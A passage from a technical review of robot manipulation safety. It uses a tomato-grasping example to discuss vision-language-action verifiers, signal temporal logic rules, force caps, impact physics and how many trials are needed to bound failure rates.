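These tests involved real contact but set no force limit. Contact counted as successful if the robot erased the marks, got the peg into a hole or spilled no liquid. In one example with the dropper, the touch score followed an estimate of grip force. But the score measures similarity and has no pass mark in newtons, so it can indicate which of two grasps is closer to "grasp lightly" but not whether either stays below 10 N.

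### Checking by vision alone

VERITAS, a simpler system, uses neither touch nor a world model. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) use a vision-language model to mark a route of five to ten points for the gripper on the first camera image. At each decision, the policy proposes five motions, and a program projects them onto the image and chooses the one closest to the route. Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model has already run, but the route doesn't change if someone moves the bowl.

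Zhang and Shah report that, across 1,160 attempts with three policies, success improved by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real arms. In simulation, the benefit levelled off beyond eight proposals and was largest on the hardest task. They suggest that a policy's proposals vary more when the policy is uncertain. If so, steering may do little for a policy that reliably grips every tomato with 12 N, because its proposals will all be similar.

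VERITAS checks only position, so two grasps that follow the same path get the same score, even if one squeezes with 4 N and the other with 14 N. Zhang and Shah also save the successful attempts and fine-tune the policy on them. On real arms, this fine-tuning worked about as well as training on the same number of human demonstrations. But if the test for success ignores force, the saved attempts could include some that crushed a tomato, and the policy would learn to repeat them.

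### Turning the instruction into a rule

A route on an image can't express a rule such as "keep the tomato above the counter until it is over the bowl". Signal temporal logic can. NL2SpaTiaL, the system from Luo and colleagues, translates instructions into such formulas by way of a tree. Suppose the instruction is to keep a red block above a blue one and touching a green one from step 5 to step 20. "Always, from 5 to 20" is at the top of the tree, "and" is below it, and the two conditions are at the ends of the branches. The resulting formula is

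G_[5,20] (Above(red, blue) and Touch(red, green))

To create the training data, the researchers used a program that generated random trees and turned each one into exact but stiff English using templates. A language model then paraphrased the English. They trained other models to recover the tree from the paraphrase and compared this with writing the formula directly. The table shows how often each method gave the correct formula, for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

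| Nesting of conditions | 8B, direct | 8B, with tree | 14B, direct | 14B, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Intermediate | 82.6% | 90.1% | 86.2% | 92.6% |
| Deep | 48.9% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 73.0% |

The tree makes little difference to simple instructions but helps a lot with complicated ones. Even so, the larger model gets more than a quarter of the most deeply nested instructions wrong. The formulas always have valid syntax, so a mistranslation can look as sound as a correct translation. For example, if a translation replaces "always" with "eventually", the rule "the grip stays below 10 N" becomes "the grip is below 10 N at some moment". Every grasp meets that rule before the fingers touch the tomato, so the verifier would accept every grasp. One safeguard would be to use the templates to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm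 it.

Luo and colleagues first used the formulas to monitor π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. In a successful attempt, the robustness value stayed positive during the required periods, while in a failed one it fluctuated as the gripper repeatedly failed to pick up a bowl. They then used the formulas as a filter. π0 proposed several short motions, and a program rejected those that broke the formula and chose the one with the highest robustness value. Both tests are illustrations of the method, and the paper does not compare success rates with and without the filter. The tests covered only position and timing, not force.

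### Planning from a formula or giving it to the policy

A filter can only choose among the policy's proposals, whereas a planner can search for a motion that satisfies the formula. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, have a language model write a formula from a fixed list of conditions. A program divides it into subtasks, such as picking up and placing, and attaches every lasting rule to each subtask. A planner then finds a path free of collisions. Ten times a second, a controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses the movements that minimise, in simplified form,

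distance from the path + effort − λ · robustness

where λ sets the weight of the rules. Because robustness is only one term in the sum, the controller can accept a small violation in order to stay closer to the path. A monitor also evaluates the rules as the arm moves. If a safety rule's robustness value falls too low, the language model receives the rule, the time and the margin, and revises the plan.

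*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the formula an input to the policy, a modified π0.5. During training, the policy first imitates recordings that satisfy their formulas, then learns to prefer these to similar recordings that break the formulas. The table compares each system with a version that doesn't use formulas. For *Logic-VLA*, the results are for formulas from the training data.

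| | STeP | Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instruction, camera image and object positions | Camera images, instruction and a finished formula |
| Output | A formula, a plan and arm movements | Movements |
| Main test | 49 simulated arm tasks with added rules | Six navigation tasks for a simulated drone |
| Attempts that obeyed the rules | 45% without formulas, 80% with | 41.3% without formulas, 82.0% with |
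| Task success | 27% without formulas, 88% with | 90.5% without formulas, 89.0% with |

*STeP* completed the task and obeyed every rule in 80% of attempts, compared with 20% for the version without formulas and 14% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. The comparison with SmolVLA is uneven because *STeP* read exact object positions from the simulator. On the standard LIBERO tasks, which have no added rules, *STeP* succeeded 82% of the time, while π0.5's developers report 97%.

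The simulated tests covered position, order and timing. On a real arm, Torshizi and colleagues also tested fragile objects. This category showed the largest gain over the version without formulas, with the share of attempts that were both successful and safe rising by up to 45 percentage points. The result is encouraging for delicate items such as tomatoes, but the paper reports no force measurements.

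Adding a force rule to *STeP* would also require a prediction model that accounts for contact. The controller predicts the arm's future joint positions but combines them with the current sensor readings. Before the fingers touch the tomato, the measured grip force is zero, so the predicted force would also be zero, and even a crushing grasp would pass the check.

*Logic-VLA* also raised rule satisfaction on formulas that were not in its training data, from 50.0% to 74.8% for formulas with new numbers and from 56.8% to 82.0% for formulas with new structures. Task success fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Training the policy to maximise robustness directly worked less well. The stronger version satisfied 78.8% of familiar rules, but its task success fell to 45.0%.

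Wang and colleagues tested only rules about the drone's position over time, not force. Between 18% and 25% of attempts still broke the rule, and the policy does not check its movements before the drone carries them out, so a hard limit would need a separate verifier.

In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since given a robot-arm policy formulas instead of the usual natural-language instructions. In simulation, the policy completed five tasks in a row in 62.3% of sequences, 8.1 percentage points more than a version of *Logic-VLA* that they adapted to the same test. The formulas specify how objects should be arranged and in what order, but not how hard to grip them.

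### When the prediction is wrong

Checking an action against a correct rule gives little protection if the predicted outcome is wrong. Wu, Si and colleagues acknowledge that errors in ViTaL's world model can build up over successive predictions, and that subtle contact events are especially difficult for the model.

Choosing the best of several predictions makes the problem worse, because the proposal that looks gentlest may be the one whose force was underestimated the most. Suppose every proposed grasp has an actual peak force of 11 N, the limit is 10 N, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 N. A single grasp then has a 16% chance of wrongly passing the check. The chance that at least one passes is 40% with three proposals and 82% with ten.

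Drawing more proposals when none is gentle enough therefore also makes a false pass more likely. Requiring a predicted peak below 8 N would reduce the chance of a false pass with ten proposals to about 1%, but the verifier would also reject some safe grasps. An engineer needs to compare predicted and measured forces on real tomatoes to choose that margin.

### Contact faster than the check

ViTaL takes 471 milliseconds to make a decision, including 216 for the visual verifier, compared with 3 for the policy alone. A hard squeeze can develop in less time than one decision takes. If a gripper with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m meets the tomato and its commanded position keeps closing at 5 cm per second, the force rises by 100 N per second and reaches the 10 N limit in a tenth of a second. At 200 N/m, the same rise would take a full second, which is enough time for another check.

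*TF²-Steering* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by splitting the work between a slow model and a fast one. Before each batch of movements, the slow model forecasts the touch readings expected at the fingertips. While the robot carries out the batch, the fast model uses this forecast and new touch readings to correct the remaining movements. The researchers also vary the delay of the touch readings during training, so the fast model learns to work with late information.

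The system scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative on six simulated tasks and 9.1 points higher on six real ones, including placing fruit. These scores measure task success or progress, not force. The network also corrects movements without testing them against a limit, so it can't guarantee that a grip stays below 10 N.

A knock against the rim of the bowl may last only 10 milliseconds, far too short for ViTaL to respond, so the much faster force controller has to limit the force during contact. But a verifier can reduce the risk beforehand by rejecting motions that approach the bowl too fast.

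The verifier can also estimate the steady grip force without a world model, using the gripper's stiffness and the closing distance, but this estimate depends on the tomato's width. If the verifier approves a 3 N grip at a stiffness of 200 N/m and the tomato is 1 cm narrower than it looked, the actual force is only 1 N and the tomato slips out.

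## Why gentleness is harder to guarantee than task completion

A verifier makes a crushed or dropped tomato less likely, but it can't rule either out. An engineer who wants to guarantee to a café that its robot will never squeeze a tomato harder than 10 N has three options. The first is to build the limit into the machine, for instance with a gripper motor too weak to exceed it. The second is to prove that the controller keeps to the limit, given certain assumptions about the robot and the tomato. The third is to test the robot many times and calculate how high its failure rate could still be.

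Weak motors, proofs and statistical bounds all have limits. A weak motor restricts how hard a gripper can squeeze an object but doesn't stop the object from falling. In their survey of manipulation safety, Kim and colleagues point out that a proof is valid only within its model, which always differs from the real world, and that a statistical bound holds only under its stated assumptions. For example, the drone planner that Sakano and colleagues describe relies on the assumption that someone has correctly translated the operator's words into formulas. A good benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because the benchmark may not include the rare cases that matter.

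A guarantee of gentleness also has to cover task completion, since a robot that never moves is perfectly gentle. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) call such a policy "safe but useless". Their procedure for testing policies whose inner workings are hidden, *CORE-RL*, counts an attempt as a failure if it misses the goal or breaks a limit. Under that definition, a robot can't be more reliable at putting the tomato in the bowl gently than at putting it there at all, because a gentle success requires completing the task. Completion is itself far from guaranteed, and the best method that Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested succeeded in 66% of attempts. Several things can make the rate of gentle completion much lower than the overall completion rate.

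### One bad moment in a motion that ends well

Many tasks have a goal that depends only on where things end up. In signal temporal logic, such a goal is a condition that must hold at some moment, while a force limit is a condition that must hold at every moment.

Retrying therefore makes the robot more likely to complete the task but also more likely to damage the tomato. As an invented example, suppose each attempt to grasp the tomato has a 50% chance of working and a 5% chance of squeezing too hard. With up to three attempts, the robot gets hold of the tomato 87.5% of the time. But if it uses all three, the chance of at least one hard squeeze is about 14%. Some failed grasps may also end the task, for example if the tomato rolls off the counter.

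Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built this irreversibility into a simulator. Every object starts with a health value of 100, which damage can only lower. At each step, a program splits the contact forces on the object into a part along its acceleration, F∥, which reflects impacts, and the rest, F⊥, which reflects squeezing and steady pressure. The damage in that step is

Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

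where α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, E is the load it can bear unharmed, and Λ is how fast damage builds up beyond that. Take a tomato with β = 1, E = 8 N and Λ = 0.5 (again illustrative). A steady grip of 4 N does no damage however long it lasts. A 20 N squeeze for five steps costs 0.5 × 12 × 5 = 30 points, and nothing the robot does afterwards restores them.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots complete a task but break a rule along the way. It checked simulated attempts against eight kinds of rule, including limits of 200 N on contact force, 5 mm on moving other objects and 15 degrees on tilting a held object. Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but each of those 15 broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of attempts. On a harder set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each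 policy's successful attempts broke a rule.

Although failed attempts broke rules more often than successful ones (58% against 22%), a policy that succeeds more often is not necessarily safer. In the kitchen tasks, one policy succeeded in 43.1% of attempts and another in 81.9%, but both kept to the rules only about half the time.

On LIBERO, the longest stretch above a force limit typically lasted a single control step, with little sign beforehand that the force was nearing the limit. A monitor that waits for the force to approach its limit would therefore have almost no time to react. A camera could catch an object that the robot had pushed aside, because the object usually stayed out of place for more than 40 steps.

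These results are more informative about collisions than about light grips, because 200 N is far more than a tomato can withstand. Fan and colleagues also warn that the simulator smooths out brief impacts. Some violations may come from the task itself. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, so either the task requires rough contact or the rule is too strict. Training can also reduce violations. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on pairs of its own successful attempts, one that followed the rules and one that didn't. On one group of tasks, the average share of attempts that followed the rules rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

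In a test closer to the tomato example, *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated gripper pick up and place soft items, some of them modelled on bakery goods. Before training any policy, the researchers squeezed each item with a scripted gripper to set how far it may deform. An attempt counts only if the robot completes the task and never deforms the item beyond that limit. They tested three policies in 12 combinations of policy, sensors, gripper commands and tasks. In every combination, some of the attempts that completed the task deformed the item too much, but the share ranged from 0.7% to 24%. At the low end, judging the whole motion hardly changes the result, so this reason matters much more for some policies than for others.

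### When a light grip can't hold the tomato

A robot that only has to complete the task can grip harder than necessary as a safety margin, but one that must also be gentle can use less extra force, and sometimes none.

Two fingers hold a tomato from the sides through friction. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, each can support a weight of up to μN, so together they hold a tomato of mass m only if

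2μN ≥ mg, which means N ≥ mg / 2μ

where g is 9.8 m/s². A 0.12 kg tomato weighs about 1.2 N. Suppose the user sets a limit of 2 N per finger, which is a grip force of 4 N by the convention that counts both sides. The friction values in the table are illustrative.

| Skin | Friction μ | Force needed per finger | Within the 2 N limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 1.2 N | Yes, with 0.8 N to spare |
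| Damp | 0.3 | 2.0 N | Only just |
| Wet | 0.25 | 2.4 N | No |

No policy or controller can hold a wet tomato this way without exceeding the limit, so more training wouldn't help. Moving the tomato narrows the range further. Accelerating it upward at 2 m/s² adds about 20% to the load, which puts the damp tomato over the limit too.

The robot may still be able to slide its fingers under the tomato, so that it no longer relies on friction, or tell the user that the limit is too low for a wet tomato. But it would first have to notice the problem, and a camera may not show how slippery the skin is. When LIBERO-PeRM's preferences contradicted the task, the trained policy often neither completed the task nor followed the preference.

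How much gentleness conflicts with task completion depends on how strict the force limit is. The 10 N limit on grip force (5 N per finger) protects the tomato from damage and still leaves the robot a workable range, from 2.4 to 10 N when the skin is dry and from 4.8 to 10 N when it is wet. The conflict arises when a user wants a much lighter touch than the fruit requires. Tabero's models showed the same pattern, succeeding somewhat less often at the mild setting and much less often at the extreme one.

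### Passing the test with one tomato

A tomato is either in the bowl or not, whoever is asking, but whether the robot put it there gently depends on the person, how ripe the fruit is, and whether a child is standing next to the counter. The same grip force may be gentle enough for a firm tomato but too strong for a ripe one. The type of task matters too. Fan and colleagues drop their rule against tilting when a robot puts a bottle in a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt to go in.

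Goals can also vary between users, whose tastes may determine which object is right. But once the robot has the right object, a program can check the goal the same way for every user, while a force limit may have to change from user to user.

A robot's behaviour can also change while the standard for judging it stays the same. In their October 2026 study, Higham and colleagues tested whether robots that still succeed after a change in their surroundings also move as they did before. They made seven kinds of change to LIBERO's simulated tasks, including changes to the camera angle, background, lighting, wording and starting position of the arm. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and VLANeXt, on all four groups of tasks and a third, OpenVLA-OFT, on one. They ran each original task 50 times and most altered versions twice, then compared only the successful attempts.

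The table shows some of the results. Each change in behaviour is the median across ten tasks.

| Policy, tasks and change | Success before | Success after | Duration | Jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial tasks, new camera angle | 98.8% | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt, spatial tasks, new camera angle | 99.2% | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| π0.5, spatial tasks, new background | 98.8% | 97.1% | +10.3% | −1.6% | +26.4% |
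| π0.5, long tasks, new background | 94.6% | 96.9% | −0.3% | +8.2% | +1.7% |

With the new camera angle, the two policies had almost the same success rate, but π0.5's successful attempts became much slower and jerkier, while VLANeXt's barely changed. With the new background, π0.5 succeeded about as often as before on the spatial tasks, but its gripper opened and closed considerably more, which can be a sign of repeated grasps. On the long tasks, its success rate rose slightly and so did its jerk.

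The spread of behaviour matters at least as much as the average, because a hard limit must hold even on the worst attempts. When the camera angle changed on the spatial tasks, the spread in gripper movement among π0.5's successful attempts more than quadrupled. Testing only with the original camera angle would have understated how much the robot's behaviour could vary.

Across all the changes, larger drops in success tended to go with larger shifts in behaviour, with correlations of 0.56 for gripper movement and 0.43 for jerk. The comparison may favour VLANeXt, because its developers chose its design based on its success on the same altered tasks. The study shows that engineers can't assume a robot moves the same way because its success rate hasn't changed. It doesn't show that any robot gripped harder, since it was done entirely in simulation and didn't measure force.

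Touch sensing may help a robot adapt to new conditions. Jing and colleagues changed the lighting, the weight of their soft objects, and the objects' stiffness, one at a time. In five of six comparisons, policies with touch input completed the task within the deformation tolerance more often than camera-only policies did. In familiar conditions, the benefit was mixed.

### How many clean attempts it takes

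If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of N attempts in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^N

A robot that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a 4.8% chance of completing 59 attempts without a failure. An engineer who sees 59 clean attempts can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 attempts, that chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean attempts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a shortcut for the upper bound, which is about 3/n after n attempts without a failure.

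GS and colleagues use a more general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which allows for some failures. A single failure raises the number of attempts needed for the 5% bound from 59 to 93. Even a robot with a real failure rate of 1%, a fifth of that bound, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to task success, but the engineer has to repeat the test more often for gentleness. Suppose a café handles four kinds of produce, wet or dry, and its staff ask for three levels of gentleness. Testing task success takes 59 attempts for each of eight combinations, or 472 in total. Testing all three levels of gentleness raises this to 24 combinations and 1,416 attempts, about 24 hours of continuous work at one attempt a minute. If the engineer wants 95% confidence that all 24 bounds hold together, a simple correction raises the requirement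 to 121 clean attempts per combination, or 2,904 in total.

Drawing 59 attempts at random from the café's normal work would take less effort and still give a valid bound on the average failure rate. But that average can be low even if the robot often fails at one kind of job. If wet peaches make up 4% of the jobs, the robot could crush every one of them and still have an overall failure rate below 5%.

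Robotics laboratories rarely test on this scale. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one leading protocol, from the TRI LBM Team, calls for 50 attempts on real hardware per task, policy and condition. Fifty attempts without a failure would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. The same team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. Updates to a policy require more testing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts with each policy. An engineer would need about as many to detect that fine-tuning had lowered the share of gentle transfers from 70% to 60%.

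Independent trials are also hard to arrange. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or run continuously. Using the same tomato 59 times would be an extreme case, since handling softens it and later trials no longer test a fresh fruit. A proper test of gentleness needs 59 tomatoes, and someone has to keep them for a few days to see which ones bruise, whereas a test of task success can reuse one tomato and needs only a photograph to check the result.

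Some methods can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which can cut the number of attempts by up to 70%. But it is designed to decide which of two policies is better, and ruling out a rare failure takes a different kind of evidence. An engineer can also record the peak force of each attempt instead of just a pass or fail. If 20 attempts all peak between 4 and 5 N, a 10 N limit looks much safer than if they peak between 4 and 9.5 N. But estimating a failure rate from those peaks requires an assumption about how often forces far outside the observed range occur, which is what the testing was meant to find out.

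### Capping the force directly

One could argue the opposite, that gentleness is easier to guarantee than task completion. A controller can cap the force on every attempt, whatever the policy does and whoever gives the instruction, but nothing can ensure that a task succeeds.

Engineers can limit the force itself by building an arm that can't push hard. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes Class I, a new category in the standard ISO 10218-1 for robots whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg and that can't travel faster than 250 mm per second or press with more than 50 N. These have to be the limits of the machine itself, without help from safety software. A cap in the controller can also work well. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) adds a layer between the policy and the motors that makes the arm yield and steps in if the force grows too large. It reports no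 violations of its force thresholds in tests on a real arm, whereas an unprotected version produced a sharp spike during a failed insertion.

Limits that protect people are also a clear example of hard constraints. The 140 N limit in the stove test applies to hands and fingers trapped by a robot. A worker in a hurry can ask for a faster or firmer motion, but the request doesn't raise the limit. The limit comes from ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) has moved most of that document's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, which puts the contact limits in an annex. The annex is formally guidance rather than a requirement, although Robotiq, which makes grippers, calls it the industry benchmark.

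Robotiq's test of its Hand-E gripper shows how narrow such a guarantee is. The company closed the gripper at full speed and force on a device with springs and padding that imitate a human hand, and the force stayed below 140 N. Robotiq states that the result applies only to the standard fingertips, since a different shape or a sharp edge could change it. Similarly, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application, including the tool and the object, can be judged safe to work beside.

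Choosing the number is one of four problems that a cap leaves open. Limits meant for people are too high for fruit, and even a Class I arm could burst the weakest tomatoes by pressing them against the counter. A cap that is too low causes the opposite problem, as with the wet tomato.

Impact is another. When a moving arm hits something, the peak force depends on the energy the arm already carries. Suppose the arm knocks a tomato against the side of the bowl. If the tomato acts like a spring of stiffness k, all the energy of a mass m moving at speed v goes into compressing it, and the peak force is roughly

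v · √(k · m)

With an illustrative moving mass of 2 kg and stiffness of 5,000 N/m, an arm moving at 25 cm per second produces a peak contact force of 25 N. The peak would be the same if the motors cut out at the instant of contact, so a cap on motor force can't prevent it. Capping the speed at 5 cm per second reduces the peak to 5 N, but the arm then takes five times as long to cover the same distance.

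A force limit that relies on sensors covers only the contact they detect, and fingertip sensors can miss a knock from the side of the gripper. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of everyday manipulation tasks, found that policies using only cameras struggle to avoid forceful collisions with objects and their surroundings. A robot with such a policy might stay within its grip limit and still knock a bowl off the counter.

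Finally, the cap itself can make the robot fail. In *CompVLA* (2026), a robot arm erasing a whiteboard pressed so hard that it triggered its built-in safety stop, which limited the force but also interrupted the task. The result can be worse when the robot is carrying something. Suppose a controller limits the grip on a wet tomato to 2 N per finger, and the tomato slips out 20 cm above the bottom of the bowl. It lands at about 2 metres per second, and with the same illustrative stiffness the formula gives a peak force of nearly 50 N. The tomato may well burst even though the grip never exceeded its limit.

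A force cap therefore guarantees only that one force stays below a set limit, while the user asked for an undamaged tomato in the bowl. The cap is still worth having, partly because it can reduce testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how to combine proof and testing for software. If a proof rules out failure in all but a share w of cases, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate within that share.

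Suppose an engineer can prove that the robot neither drops nor over-squeezes a dry tomato, and one tomato in ten is wet. To keep the overall failure rate below 1%, the robot has to fail on fewer than 10% of the wet ones. Testing this takes 29 attempts without a failure on wet tomatoes, instead of 299 on a random mixture. This reduction depends on the proof's assumptions and on the share of wet tomatoes. If the café starts washing its tomatoes just before the robot handles them, nearly all will be wet, and 29 attempts will no longer be enough.
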